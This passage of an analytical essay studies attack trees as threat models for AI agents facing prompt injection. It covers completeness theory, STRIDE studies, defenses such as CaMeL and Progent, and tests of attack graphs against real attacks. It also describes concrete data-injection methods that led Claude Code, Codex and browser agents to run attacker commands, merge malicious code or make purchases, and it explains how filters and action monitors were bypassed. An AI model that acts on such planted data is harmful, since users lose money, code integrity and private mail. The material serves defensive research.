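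They ran the system with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on seven sample applications. It produced 12 threats and about 240 attack steps per application, in nine minutes and for less than eight dollars. They then had the same model do the whole job in a single request instead of in separate stages. The table shows the scores for both methods.

| Output | Separate stages | Single request |
|---|---|---|
| Threats | 0.63 | 0.71 |
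| Attack trees | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Matching steps to techniques | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| Countermeasures | 0.68 | 0.78 |

For threats, trees and countermeasures, 0.5 means acceptable and 0.75 means good. The matching scores are the share of matches that the raters accepted, with no partial credit, so 0.29 isn't directly comparable with those scores. It is still low, and the single request scored more than twice as high on the same test. In one rejected match, the step was an insider having permission to read a database, and the program matched it to a technique for running code on a cloud service.

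Leo and colleagues argue that the separate stages give better coverage, with 240 steps per application compared with 87 for the single request, and many more different techniques. But they count techniques from all the matches, including the 71% that the raters rejected. Assuming the single request matched every step, counting only accepted matches removes most of the advantage, leaving averages of about 70 accepted matches per application for the separate stages and 55 for the single request.

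The raters were language models too. Three graded each item, and a fourth could confirm or lower the grades but not raise them. The three usually agreed. A judge from a different model family came within one grade of the panel in 97.6% of its judgments on the graded items, but gave the same grade only about half the time. Leo and colleagues had started collecting reviews by human experts, but the published scores don't depend on them.

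A human or AI reader can judge whether a tree's steps follow from each other, whether they fit the described application and whether a countermeasure is specific enough to carry out. These raters worked from the same summary of the application as the agents that drew the trees. If the summary left out a component, the raters couldn't notice that attacks on it were missing, and they might have marked down a threat that correctly mentioned it. They also couldn't tell whether an attack would work, because that would require carrying it out. Leo and colleagues leave this to future work, and they acknowledge that raters and agents may share blind spots.

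The system also gives every step a probability of success, but nobody has compared these probabilities with the results of attacks. A formula calculates them from features such as the step's depth in the tree and how closely its wording resembles the matched technique. Similar wording is no evidence that an attack will succeed, and most of the matches are wrong. The system gives preconditions a probability of 1. In the paper's worked example, an insider reads a chatbot's stored conversations, and the precondition is that the insider has permission to read the database. The calculated probability therefore leaves out the likelihood that such an insider exists.

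### The four stages in each model

The table shows where the models drawn by hand or by rule place the stages of an injection.

| System modeled | Setup | Retrieval | Compliance | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Part of a vector, such as a support email | Part of the same vector | Rated Low, Moderate or High | A separate objective, with a vector for each way out |
| Healthcare assistant | A foothold, such as a stolen key, or a poisoned source | No node | The score of a similar software flaw | Merged with compliance |
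| Multi-agent applications | A fact that an agent receives outside input | Facts about which agents exchange data | A database record and a missing guardrail | A fact that an agent can send output |

The trees drawn by AI agents don't have to include any of these stages. An injection tree would contain a retrieval step only if an agent added one. If the agent labeled that step a precondition, its probability would be 1.

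None of the models includes a separate likelihood for retrieval. This does little harm for OpenClaw, because the agent reads every support email. Treating setup and retrieval as one vector also prevents the impossible combinations that appeared in the first drawing of the company's tree. The healthcare tree, however, allows pointless combinations, such as intercepting a user's web traffic and then poisoning a database. In CVSS, the factor closest to retrieval is user interaction, which the healthcare model sets to "none" for indirect injection. If an analyst decided that a user must first ask a question that leads the assistant to the payload, the execution score would fall from 3.89 to 2.84.

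Leaving out retrieval matters more for an agent that reads only some of what outsiders write. The coding company could halve the share of issues its agent reads, or accept only issues from trusted authors. A model without a retrieval step would have to represent either change somewhere else.

The OpenClaw trees represent the action stage best because they list the ways data can leave and show which ones each defense blocks. An analyst can check this list against the software. The healthcare trees don't represent the tools that a manipulated model could call, so they can't show the benefit of removing one.

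The compliance rating can be compared with test results. Van hamme and colleagues rate manipulation through a customer's email as High because the deployment has no defense against it. In Zhao and colleagues' tests of OpenClaw with Claude Opus 4.6, only 2% of the email attacks succeeded. High is still a sensible rating for a defender who expects the attacker to keep trying, but it is an assumption about compliance, not an estimate of it. If an analyst rated this objective Low because of the 2%, the minimum rule would put the risk at 3 even with no defenses, so the sandbox, the recipient list and the cleaning of replies would appear to have no effect.

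## When is an attack tree complete?

An attack tree is complete if it contains every attack that is possible in the system. The first drawing of the company's tree had a different fault: six of its twelve attacks could not happen. An analyst can find impossible attacks by checking each attack in the tree. Missing attacks are harder to find because they aren't there to check. Gadyatskaya and Trujillo-Rasua's *New Directions in Attack Tree Research* lists checking trees for both faults among the work the field still has to do. It also notes that analysts have no precise guidelines for designing a tree.

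The word "complete" can stand for three claims:

- Each node's children cover that node, so there is no other way to achieve its goal.
- The tree covers a formal model of the system, so it contains every attack that is possible in the model.
- The model covers the real system, so nothing an attacker could do is missing from the model.

We can prove the first two because trees and models are both mathematical objects. The third compares a model with the world, so only observation can support it.

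### A window in the roof

*Is my attack tree correct?* (Audinot, Pinchinat and Kordy, 2017) shows how to check the first claim. It models the system as a transition system, a finite set of states with arrows for the possible changes. In the paper's example, an attacker outside a building wants to reach a safe in the inner room without being caught on camera. Each state records where the attacker is, which keys they hold, which doors are locked, whether the window is open, and whether the camera is on. The attacker can climb through the window if it is open. Otherwise they have to collect two keys, go through the outer room and switch off the camera on the way.

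Each node in their trees has a starting condition and a final condition. The node stands for all paths through the system that lead from one to the other. An OR node combines its children by pooling their paths, and a sequential AND joins the paths end to end. An ordinary AND accepts any path that the children's paths cover between them, even if they overlap. If $P$ is the set of paths for a node and $C$ the set that its children give in combination, there are four properties to check:

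| Property | Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Meet | $C\cap P\neq\varnothing$ | At least one way in the tree achieves the goal |
| Under-Match | $C\subseteq P$ | Every way in the tree achieves the goal |
| Over-Match | $C\supseteq P$ | Every way to achieve the goal is in the tree |
| Match | $C=P$ | Both of the above |

The root of the example has two children, one for attacks that start with the window open and one for attacks that start with it closed. Together they cover every path to the safe, so the root has the Match property. Audinot and colleagues then add a second window, in the roof, and change both children so that they apply only when the roof window is closed. An attacker who climbs in through the roof now achieves the root's goal without achieving either child's, so the root still has Under-Match but no longer has Over-Match.

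The result depends on how the labels are worded. If the children had kept their original conditions, the root would have passed the check, because the second child required only that the first window be closed, which is also true when the attacker comes through the roof. The gap would have been one level down, where that child divides into switching off the camera and reaching the room, because an attacker who comes through the roof never touches the camera. An analyst therefore has to check every node. If Over-Match holds at every node, the leaves together cover the root, so the second claim also holds. The second claim can still hold when Over-Match fails at a node, because another branch may contain the missing attack.

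Audinot and colleagues consider Under-Match sufficient for finding a vulnerability, but say that a defender designing countermeasures needs Over-Match. They expect trees drawn by people rarely to have the Match property. Experts usually start from a few example attacks, which guarantees only Meet.

For OR nodes and sequential ANDs, all four properties can be checked in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows at a manageable rate with the size of the problem. For ordinary ANDs, checking Meet is NP-complete and checking Under-Match is co-NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Over-Match and Match have only a known upper limit for ordinary ANDs, as both lie in co-NP. The company's tree consists almost entirely of ORs and sequential ANDs, so it belongs to the easier group. But the size of the problem includes the number of states, which can be enormous even for a simple system.

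### Attacks that the tree leaves out

Pinchinat, Fila and colleagues (2019) addressed the second claim in *Attack trees: a notion of missing attacks*. In their version, the tree's leaves and the labels on the system's arrows are both actions. A missing attack is a path that starts where some attack in the tree starts, ends where some attack in the tree ends, and is not in the tree. It cannot visit any state twice, which rules out attacks that differ from known ones only by an added loop.

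In one example, an attacker can disable two alarms one at a time, in either order, or disable both at once by cutting the power. Suppose the tree has a single leaf, "disable alarm 1". Under the definition, the tree is missing three attacks: the two orders and the power cut. The power cut is the dangerous one, because an expert who protected only the switch on alarm 1 would leave it open. Pinchinat and colleagues intend each flagged path as a warning and leave the expert to decide whether it is a real attack.

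A tree can also meet the definition and still omit attacks. The route through the roof would not count as missing, because it starts with the roof window open and no attack in that tree starts from such a state. The method finds new routes between known endpoints, so it can't help an analyst who has overlooked a starting point or a kind of harm.

Deciding whether a tree is missing any attacks is co-NP-hard. Pinchinat and colleagues also proved that, for trees with only OR, AND and sequential AND nodes, the problem is no harder than the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, one level above NP. Their software decides only whether a given sequence of actions belongs to the tree, a smaller problem that is still NP-complete.

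### An agent's transitions

Both methods start from a finite list of states and transitions. For a building, someone can make this list by walking around and writing down the doors and windows. An agent's next step depends on its whole context, including any text an outsider has put there. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{500}$ possible payloads of just 100 tokens, and each puts the agent in a different state. Finding the transition from any of these states requires running the model, which may respond differently the next time.

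Audinot and colleagues call finiteness a realistic assumption because analysts can often group an infinite number of states into a finite number of classes. For an agent, the obvious classes are payloads it follows and payloads it doesn't. But an analyst can't sort texts into these classes by reading them, so to model the system this way, the analyst would have to assume what they want to find out.

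A cruder way to make the system finite is to assume that once the agent has read an outsider's text, the AI model may propose any tool call. The resulting system includes everything the AI model could do, and software can check a tree against it. This formalizes Willison's advice to assume that injections succeed. But because every payload works under this assumption, the analyst learns nothing about whether the AI model would comply with an injection and can't account for a defense that makes compliance rarer.

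### How many threats analysts overlook

Analysts rarely have a formal model, so they rely on their own judgment. Several experiments have measured how much people miss, mostly with students and methods other than attack trees.

The most detailed figures concern STRIDE, Microsoft's method for finding threats to software. The name stands for six kinds of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Analysts draw a diagram of how data moves through the system, then go through a catalog of twelve trees of typical threats and decide which apply. In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen had 41 computer science students, in ten teams, apply STRIDE to an online publishing system for newspapers.

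The teams spent an average of 25 hours on the task. About four fifths of the threats they reported were correct, but they found 36% of the threats that applied. Individual teams missed between two and 52 threats, and those that spent longer did not find more. In a third year, 16 other students analyzed a version of the system with some security controls and found 31% of the threats that applied.

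The threats counted as missed were all in a catalog the students had in front of them. Scandariato and colleagues took the leaves of STRIDE's own trees that applied to the system and checked which ones were absent from each report. An attack missing from the catalog couldn't count as overlooked, so the 36% measures how well the teams covered a known list and doesn't account for threats nobody had listed. The teams also seemed unaware of how much they had missed, an impression their oral exams confirmed.

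A method's speed and accuracy are poor indicators of how many threats it misses. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2022) compared two ways of going through the diagram in an experiment with 45 students. It found no significant difference in correct threats per hour or in the share of reported threats that were correct. The 2018 experiment that it repeated also found no difference on these measures, but did find one in the share of threats discovered, which the replication didn't measure.

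Attack trees have compared fairly well with misuse cases, which are written scenarios of how someone might abuse a system. According to *A limited technical background is sufficient for attack-defense tree acceptability* (2025), Opdahl and Sindre found that attack trees allowed better analysis. *Comparing attack trees and misuse cases in an industrial setting* describes a later experiment with practitioners at their workplaces, where attack trees tended to help people identify more threats, as in earlier experiments with students. Misuse cases had the advantage of drawing attention to threats from earlier stages of development. These comparisons don't measure how many threats both methods miss.

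The number of threats can also be misleading. In *Finding security threats that matter*, Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues compared two methods in two industrial case studies. Participants found the same number of threats in a given time with either method, but twice as many high-priority threats with one of them.

Expertise doesn't guarantee completeness either. Meland, Bernsmed and colleagues asked students to draw bow-tie diagrams, which place an unwanted event in the middle, its causes on one side and its consequences on the other. The students covered most of the threats and consequences that experts had identified, and found others that the experts had not. It therefore helps to have several people draw the tree separately and pool the results, though they can still all miss the same attack.

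Van hamme and colleagues, who drew the trees for OpenClaw, claim that a tree makes gaps easy to locate. The STRIDE results count against the broadest reading of that claim, since the students worked from trees and still missed most of the threats. The claim is more plausible if it means only that a tree shows where a newly discovered attack belongs and which existing defenses it would have to get past.

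### Planted data

Every compliance leaf so far has stood for a model that follows a planted instruction. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (July 2026), Choi, Kim and colleagues describe attacks in which the model keeps working on the user's task but relies on false data. They call this agent data injection and count it as a kind of indirect prompt injection.

The attack exploits a distinction within the material that an agent reads. When an email tool returns a message, the mail service supplies the sender's address, but the sender writes the body. Let $I$ be the instructions from the developer and user, $D_T$ the trusted data, $D_U$ the untrusted data and $D_A$ the attacker's addition to it. An ordinary planted instruction works if the model behaves roughly as though the addition were part of the instructions:

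$$\text{LLM}\big(I,(D_T,\,D_U\Vert D_A)\big)\approx\text{LLM}\big(I\Vert D_A,\,(D_T,D_U)\big).$$

Data injection works if the model behaves as though the addition were trusted data:

$$\text{LLM}\big(I,(D_T,\,D_U\Vert D_A)\big)\approx\text{LLM}\big(I,\,(D_T\Vert D_A,\,D_U)\big).$$

An attacker can make a model mistake one item of data for two by imitating the punctuation that separates items. For example, the body of an email might contain what looks like the end of that email and the start of another from a colleague. The email tool marks the attacker's quotation marks as ordinary text, which would stop a conventional program from misreading them. But a language model doesn't read punctuation by strict rules, so it may still see two emails. GPT-5.2 accepted the false data in 38.8% of cases even when the researchers used dollar signs where the format requires quotation marks.

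Choi and colleagues demonstrated three attacks on agents that companies had already released:

- In a product review, the attacker describes a "Read More" button and gives it the number that the agent uses for the page's real "Buy Now" button. An agent that is summarizing the reviews clicks it and makes a purchase. This worked on Claude in Chrome, Antigravity and Nanobrowser. It failed on ChatGPT Atlas, which gives buttons random identifiers that an attacker can't predict.
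- In a comment on a GitHub issue, the attacker includes what looks like a second comment, by one of the project's maintainers, recommending a command. A developer has told the agent to apply only the maintainer's fix, and the agent runs the attacker's command.
- In the description of a pull request, the attacker includes what looks like the record of a tool call that fetched the code and found it harmless. The agent concludes that it has already seen the code, and merges the real, malicious version.

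The GitHub attacks worked on Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. All three agents ask the user for approval by default, but they base their explanation of the action on the false data, so the action looks reasonable. This is a more serious version of the company's problem with its reviewer, because even a person who reads the agent's whole explanation would find nothing wrong with it.

The researchers compared the two kinds of attack using AgentDojo with GPT-5.2. Without added defenses, the model looked almost immune to AgentDojo's 935 planted instructions, which succeeded 0.2% of the time, or about twice. But the 108 data injections that the researchers wrote succeeded 49.1% of the time, or 53 times. The gap would probably be smaller between equally determined attackers, because nobody had adapted the existing set of planted instructions to GPT-5.2, while the researchers designed the data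 injections knowing the format in which the agent received its data.

Suppose the company's analyst had tested GPT-5.2 with the planted instructions and written 0.002 on the compliance leaf. The number would have been accurate for planted instructions but would not have covered planted data. The parent node should be "the model proposes the call that the attacker wants", with two children, "it obeys a planted instruction" and "it acts on planted data". A tree with only the first child has Under-Match but not Over-Match, and the missing child is the larger route. Labeling the leaf "the payload influences the model" would only have hidden the problem, because the label covers data injection but the analyst would still have tested it with instructions.

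The omission also affects the value of defenses. A filter trained to recognize planted instructions caught 35% of them but none of the 108 data injections. Another defense uses a model to check whether the agent's actions fit the user's request. It let 94 of the 108 through because the actions did fit, and it gave the right reason for only one of the 14 it flagged. But GitHub Next's filter should still stop the forged maintainer's comment if it admits only trusted authors, because it checks the comment's real author.

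The tree does make the gap easy to locate, as Van hamme and colleagues claim, but only after someone has found the attack. Even a systematic search might have missed the attack. Chang and colleagues use nine questions to divide injections into 512 kinds, but none of the questions is about whether the model takes the payload for an instruction or for data. Then, in August, the security company Forcepoint described a related attack in which an agent stores hidden text from a web page as a fact. According to TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*, the agent then trusts it in unrelated tasks weeks later.

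### An early-2025 tree and later attacks

It is fairer to test an attack tree against attacks that were unknown when it was drawn, because it is easy to find a branch that covers a known attack. Suppose an analyst in early 2025 drew a tree from published descriptions of injection. Greshake and colleagues had already described payloads in search results and emails. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, had included indirect injection in its 2025 list of risks for applications built on language models. One of its examples was a hidden instruction that makes the model insert an image whose address carries a private conversation to the attacker. The tree would also have had a catch-all leaf for the misuse of other tools.

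The first attack to try on the tree is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Aim Security made public in June 2025. The attacker sent an employee an email containing a payload. When the employee later asked Copilot a related question, Copilot could retrieve the email, follow the payload and put private data into the URL of an image, which loaded without a click.

The table compares this tree with EchoLeak and four attacks from July 2026. "Yes" means a specific leaf describes the step, and "broadly" means only a general leaf does.

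| Attack | Setup and retrieval | Compliance | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Yes (email) | Yes | Yes (image address) |
| Fake documentation for a Python library | Yes (search result) | Yes | Broadly (payment) |
| GitLost | Broadly (issue) | Yes | Broadly (public comment) |
| Data injection through a product review | Yes (web page) | No | Broadly (purchase) |
| Forged click in Claude for Chrome | No | No | Broadly (reading private mail) |

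The early tree would have contained all of EchoLeak's steps, and Microsoft had defended against several of them. Copilot had a filter for injected instructions, which the attacker avoided by writing the email as if to a human reader. Copilot also removed links to outside sites, but not links written in a less common notation. The page could load images only from approved addresses, but these included a Microsoft service that would fetch the attacker's address on request. The early tree lacked these three ways around the defenses. An analyst could have added a leaf such as "the payload gets past the filter" without knowing how, and that would have been enough to show that the filter might fail.

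The last attack in the table falls outside the tree. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that the security company Manifold found a way for any other browser extension to take control of Claude for Chrome. Claude's extension waits for the user to click before it starts one of nine built-in tasks, such as reading Gmail, but it didn't check whether the click was real, so another extension could forge one with six lines of code. No one planted any text, so the attack needed neither retrieval nor compliance in the sense used here. This arguably isn't prompt injection, but it exposes the user's mail just as much, so a company that wants to protect its mail should make exposure of that mail the root instead of "an injection succeeds".

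A second report from that month, *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked* (Fadilpašić, 2026), has a similar lesson. It describes how a phishing link could have led to malicious agents in a company's workspace. An attacker who can create an agent doesn't need to plant a payload for it.

This test is still weaker than a prediction, because whoever scores it already knows the attacks and can interpret "broadly" generously. A leaf such as "misuse of other tools" would match almost anything, and the company couldn't have used it to decide which tool to restrict. A stricter rule is to count a leaf only if a defense chosen for it in advance would have stopped the step. By that standard, the early tree does well on payloads in email and search results but poorly on actions. The choice of attacks also biases the test against the tree, because researchers and journalists publish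 what is new, and new attacks are more likely than ordinary ones to be missing from a catalog.

### Listing tools instead of texts

A defender can reply that none of this matters much if the tree is complete at the action stage. Nobody can list every text that might mislead a model, but the developer has to give the agent a list of its tools, and its permissions are recorded. If only certain tool calls can cause the harm, every attack must use one of them, so a tree with a leaf for each of these calls is complete at that stage, even if it is incomplete at earlier ones. The crude transition system, in which a model may propose any call once it has read an outsider's text, is enough to prove this.

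The company's restricted token is the simplest case. It works equally well against planted instructions, false data and forged clicks, so the analyst didn't need to know about data injection to recommend it.

Most agents need access to something valuable, so the defense has to distinguish good uses of a tool from bad ones. CaMeL, a design published in 2025, does this by tracking where data comes from. As Choi and colleagues explain, it divides the work between two models. The main model chooses the tool calls and never reads untrusted text. A second model, which can't call tools, reads that text and extracts values such as an address or a date. Ordinary code labels these values with their origin and applies rules about which values each tool may receive.

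Choi and colleagues tested three versions of CaMeL with their data injections. Using two models without any rules reduced the success rate from 49.1% to 25.0%. This protected the choice of tools, but the second model could still extract a false value, which the main model then passed to a tool. Adding the rules reduced the rate only to 23.1%, because a programming error removed the labels when the second model extracted a value, so the rules no longer treated the value as untrusted. The strict version stopped all 108 attacks. It also tracks indirect influence, as when untrusted data determines which step comes next.

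The table compares it with the two cheaper defenses for which they report both measures. One is Progent, the rule-based program that Narisetty and colleagues also tested. The other adds random characters to the names of data fields so that an attacker can't imitate them.

| Defense | Data injections that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Random field names | 28.7% | 83.3% |
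| Progent | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| CaMeL, strict version | 0% | 36.5% |

The strict version supports the defender's reply, since it stopped attacks that its designers had apparently not planned for. But it also reduced the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 83 to 35, out of 96.

The reply rests on several assumptions, the first of which concerns the list of tools. "Run a shell command" is one entry, but it covers everything the computer can do, and a browser tool is nearly as broad. For agents with such tools, the reply only replaces an open-ended list of texts with an open-ended list of commands. A narrow tool can also be harmful if the attacker controls its input. In the shopping attack, the agent was allowed to click, and the harm came from which button it clicked. The leaves therefore have to distinguish between uses of a tool, and someone has to write rules that identify the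 harmful ones. Progent's result shows that such rules are hard to write, since more than a fifth of the attacks complied with them.

The code that enforces the rules also has to work. The error in CaMeL and the missing check in Claude for Chrome were both ordinary programming mistakes in the part of the system that this kind of tree treats as reliable. And the list has to be updated whenever the agent gets a new tool or a token with broader permissions, because either one adds leaves to the tree.

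Finally, the reply holds only if harm requires a tool call. Some of the data injections added a false entry to a list of transactions, which changed the total that the agent reported to its user. The site that imitated DeBank was likewise designed only to elicit a false recommendation. In such attacks the answer itself does the harm, and restricting permissions cannot prevent it without making the agent useless. Choi and colleagues had to extend CaMeL's rules to cover the final answer before they could test CaMeL on these cases. An analyst can similarly add "the agent tells the user something false" to the action stage, but that leaf is as open-ended as the payloads.

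## How such models fared against real attacks elsewhere

The imagined tree from early 2025 contained all of EchoLeak's steps, but it didn't show that Microsoft's defenses would fail to stop them. Whether such a tree predicted the attack depends on what one means by "predict". Engineers in other fields have used attack trees, attack graphs and fault trees for much longer, and a few researchers have compared them with real attacks or accidents. In these comparisons, the word can mean four things:

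- Coverage: the attack that happened was in the model.
- Ranking: the attacks that the model rated as more likely succeeded more often.
- Calibration: the model's probabilities matched the frequencies, so that about one in ten of the attacks with a 10% chance succeeded.
- Advice: the defense that the model recommended reduced the harm.

A model can do well on one of these and badly on another. If the company's tree listed every possible tool call, it would cover every attack that uses a tool, but it wouldn't rank them. A model whose probabilities are all ten times too high can still put the attacks in the right order. Restricting the agent's token is sound advice whatever the probabilities are, but a defender who relies on a wrong ranking may fix the wrong thing first.

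### Two teams against eight networks

The most direct test comes from computer networks. *An empirical test of the accuracy of an attack graph analysis tool* (Sommestad and Sandström, 2015) compared the output of MulVAL, which derives possible attacks from rules and data about a network, with what two teams of attackers achieved. Sommestad and Sandström knew of no earlier test of an attack graph tool against observed attacks.

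They set up more than a thousand virtual machines and monitored 199 of them, which belonged to eight made-up organizations. The machines ran common software, including several versions of Windows and Linux, and some had gone a decade without an update. Scripts simulated office workers by following the recorded habits of 17 real people, except that the scripts clicked every link and opened every attachment they received.

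One team came from the Swedish Defence Research Agency and the other from the Swedish armed forces. Both used only publicly available tools and known attacks. Over 48 hours in November 2012, they tried to break into the networks and find secret keys hidden there. They logged 134 attempts and took full control of 40 machines.

MulVAL's inputs were the layout of the networks, the firewall rules, the known flaws reported by the commercial scanner Nexpose, and a list of machines whose users would click on anything. It worked out whether an attacker on the internet could take full control of each machine. The resulting graphs contained 495,360 attack paths, or about 2,500 per machine.

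| MulVAL's prediction | Attackers took full control | Attackers did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible | 6 | 74 | 80 |
| Impossible | 34 | 85 | 119 |

Attackers took over 29% of the machines that MulVAL rated as impossible to take over but only 8% of those it rated as possible, the opposite of what its ratings implied. MulVAL was right about 91 of the 199 machines (46%), while predicting that every machine would survive would have been right for 159 (80%). It had found a route to only six of the 40 machines that fell. Nobody acted on its advice, but securing all 80 machines on its list would have directly protected only those six. MulVAL gave no probabilities, so the exercise couldn't test its calibration.

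The 74 machines that were not broken into despite a "possible" rating are weak evidence against MulVAL. A team may run out of time or never try the right attack. These teams were also looking for keys, so they had no reason to take over every machine they could. Sommestad and Sandström note that the attackers rarely tried a reliable attack from MulVAL's paths on these machines. The teams mostly guessed passwords, emailed malware and looked for flaws in web applications. The 34 machines in the other row are much stronger evidence, because a single break-in proves that an "impossible" rating was wrong.

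### Why the "impossible" machines fell

The scanner caused part of the problem. On all 34 machines, the attackers used a flaw that Nexpose had not reported. They used one Windows flaw, CVE-2008-4250, to compromise 24 of the 40 machines they took over. The reversed ranking may therefore result largely from a single omission, and a different set of machines might have produced a less striking table.

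But a better scan would not have been enough. When Sommestad and Sandström added the missing flaws by hand, MulVAL's rating changed for only seven of the 34 machines. It rated the other 27 as machines where an attacker could run programs but not take full control. Under its rules, exploiting a flaw over the network gives an attacker only limited rights, and full control requires another flaw on the machine itself, but each of the missing flaws can give an attacker full control at once. Even for the 13 machines that MulVAL now rated correctly, none of its paths matched what the attackers had done, because the paths included steps they hadn't needed.

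Sommestad and Sandström then corrected the rights by hand as well. They report in their results section that MulVAL now found all 40 machines, but in their conclusion that it found all but one. An easier way to find all 40 with the corrected scan is to count a machine as possible if the attacker can gain any rights on it. But under that rule, MulVAL also rated the vast majority of the surviving machines as possible, so its ratings no longer helped a defender decide which machines to protect first.

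Sommestad and Sandström answer several objections to the test. The networks were unusually vulnerable, but their flaws were old and well known, which should have made prediction easier. The attackers chose their targets instead of trying machines at random, but real attackers do the same. To the objection that the exercise tested the scanner rather than attack graphs, they reply that researchers had promoted attack graphs as practical because a scanner could supply the data automatically, although an earlier study had found that scanners detect only about half of the flaws in a network. Still, the test covered one tool in one exercise, on artificial networks without the custom software that many companies run, and they advise caution and ask for more tests.

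Similar errors can occur in an injection tree. An analyst who tests only planted instructions will leave out planted data, just as the scanner left out flaws. An analyst may also write that a payload can only change the agent's summary when it can trigger a tool call, which is like underestimating the rights that a flaw gives. The data on injection is also worse, because no scanner can list the payloads that work on a model, and the database for ATAG, the extension of MulVAL to AI agents, has only 44 records.

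The test is more encouraging about the action stage. Every error that Sommestad and Sandström traced came from the data on flaws and what those flaws allow. None came from the network layout, which they took from validated configuration files, or from the firewall rules, which they took from the firewalls' own settings. A developer can likewise read an agent's permissions from its configuration, so a tree's action leaves should be more reliable than its compliance leaf.

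### Assuming the worst

Some attack graph tools avoid judging how hard a flaw is to exploit. *Evaluating and Strengthening Enterprise Network Security Using Attack Graphs* (Lippmann, Ingols and colleagues, 2005) describes NetSPA, which turns an attack graph into a short list of machines to patch first. NetSPA assumes that an attacker who can reach a flaw will exploit it. Lippmann and colleagues defend this assumption with figures from 2004, when roughly 70% of newly announced flaws were easy to exploit. For flaws that required someone to write attack code, the code appeared six days after the announcement on average.

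Willison's advice to assume that injections succeed applies the same assumption to language models. Under this assumption, misjudging how hard a flaw is to exploit doesn't reduce coverage, but the tool still misses flaws that aren't on its list. The assumption also prevents the tool from ranking flaws by how likely attackers are to use them.

NetSPA mainly produces advice on how to secure a network. Lippmann and colleagues report that in trials on networks of up to 3,400 machines, it accurately identified a few machines that outsiders could use as stepping stones. Testing that advice would require patching those machines in one copy of a network, leaving another copy unchanged, and comparing how far attackers get in each. Ten years later, Sommestad and Sandström found no study that had tested the accuracy of NetSPA or similar tools under realistic conditions.

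### Agreement with experts

Attackers are expensive to hire, so some researchers have asked experts to judge a model's output instead. The Cyber Security Modeling Language (CySeMoL), a tool for assessing the security of a system's design, and its successor were both tested this way. *Empirical test of a tool for cyber security vulnerability assessment*, a thesis, describes the successor's test on a model of an industrial control system. Four security experts drew attack paths for a scenario, and the tool generated its own. All the paths were put in a standard format, and a fifth expert graded how probable they seemed. The tool's paths seemed as probable as the experts' paths. An earlier test of CySeMoL had a similar result.

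This is weaker evidence than the Swedish exercise because no attack took place. The test compared the tool's ranking with expert opinion and didn't assess calibration or advice. The single grader also worked for the company involved in the study. The test was a poor measure of coverage, because the tool could miss any attack that the experts had also missed without getting a lower grade. The language models that graded Amazon's automatically drawn trees had the same limitation.

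The test does support the claim that a company without a security expert might use the tool to get roughly the paths an expert would draw. But the STRIDE experiments and the students who found threats that experts had missed show that human judgment is an uncertain standard.

### Car attacks that the models may have known

A more recent study compared attack graphs with real attacks that had already taken place. *GARAGE* (Pi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model draws an attack graph for a car from a description of its electronics. The model can consult a collection of 12,786 software flaws and 140 reports of security incidents. The researchers chose four published attacks, on a Jeep Cherokee, a Mercedes-Benz, a Nissan Leaf and a BMW i3. When testing each attack, they removed reports of it from the collection and left the car's make and model out of the request.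 Eight language models each drew ten graphs per car, 320 in all.

In a separate run, the language model Claude 4.5 Sonnet compared each graph with a reconstruction of the real attack. The main score measures how much of the chain holds together, and steps after a broken one score zero. Pi and colleagues report this score out of 100, although its parts total only 90. The three proprietary models averaged 59.0 and the five open-weight models averaged 39.2.

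The Jeep was the hardest car. In the real attack, researchers broke in through the cellular network, took control of the head unit (the computer behind the dashboard screen), and replaced the software on a chip that connects the head unit to the car's internal network. They could then send commands to the steering and brakes. The table shows how many times in ten attempts the judge rated each step fully valid.

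| Step | Gemini 3.0 Flash | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the target | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Get in over the network | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Take over the head unit | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| Keep access after a restart | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Replace the gateway chip's software | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Translate commands for the car's network | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Control the steering | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Control the brakes or engine | 5 | 5 | 1 |

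These results are less impressive because the models had probably encountered the Jeep attack in training. It is one of the best-known car hacks, and its technical report had been public for years. A model could still know the attack after it was removed from the collection, and hiding the car's name doesn't help much if the model can recognize the car from its parts. The researchers had also reconstructed the car descriptions from public technical reports, so the descriptions could have pointed toward the components that mattered.

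A control experiment by Pi and colleagues strengthens this suspicion. Without the collection, the average score over all models and cars was 47.8, compared with 46.6 with it. For the Jeep, the score was 38.6 without it and 33.9 with it. They attribute the models' success without the collection to knowledge from training. That could be general knowledge of how cars work or a memory of these particular attacks, and the experiment can't show which.

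Some of the errors suggest that the models were not simply recalling a memorized report of the attack. The attackers kept access to the Jeep by using a particular location in its file system, and no model got that step fully right in any attempt. GPT-5.2 usually guessed ordinary web ports as the entry point, but the real attack used an unusual service on another port. A fairer test would use attacks published after the models' training ended.

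The scores also depend on how much detail the researchers gave about the real attack. The average score was 66.4 for the BMW attack, which they described in broad terms such as "USB interface" and "central gateway", and 33.9 for the Jeep attack, whose description included exact file locations and message codes. Across all four cars, the graphs covered 95% of the entry points and 99% of the final effects on the vehicle, but only 15% of the steps in which the attacker's code runs. Entry points and final effects, such as a wireless connection and false commands to the brakes, can be guessed from a single earlier car hack.

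GARAGE therefore offers some evidence that the graphs cover past attacks, mostly at the level of broad tactics. The scoring didn't penalize valid alternative paths, so it doesn't show whether attackers would prefer the paths in the graphs, and nobody tested a defense based on them. A defender would also have to check everything by hand, because 77% of the graphs contained at least one invented element, such as an identifier for a flaw that doesn't exist.

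### A tree adjusted to past fraud

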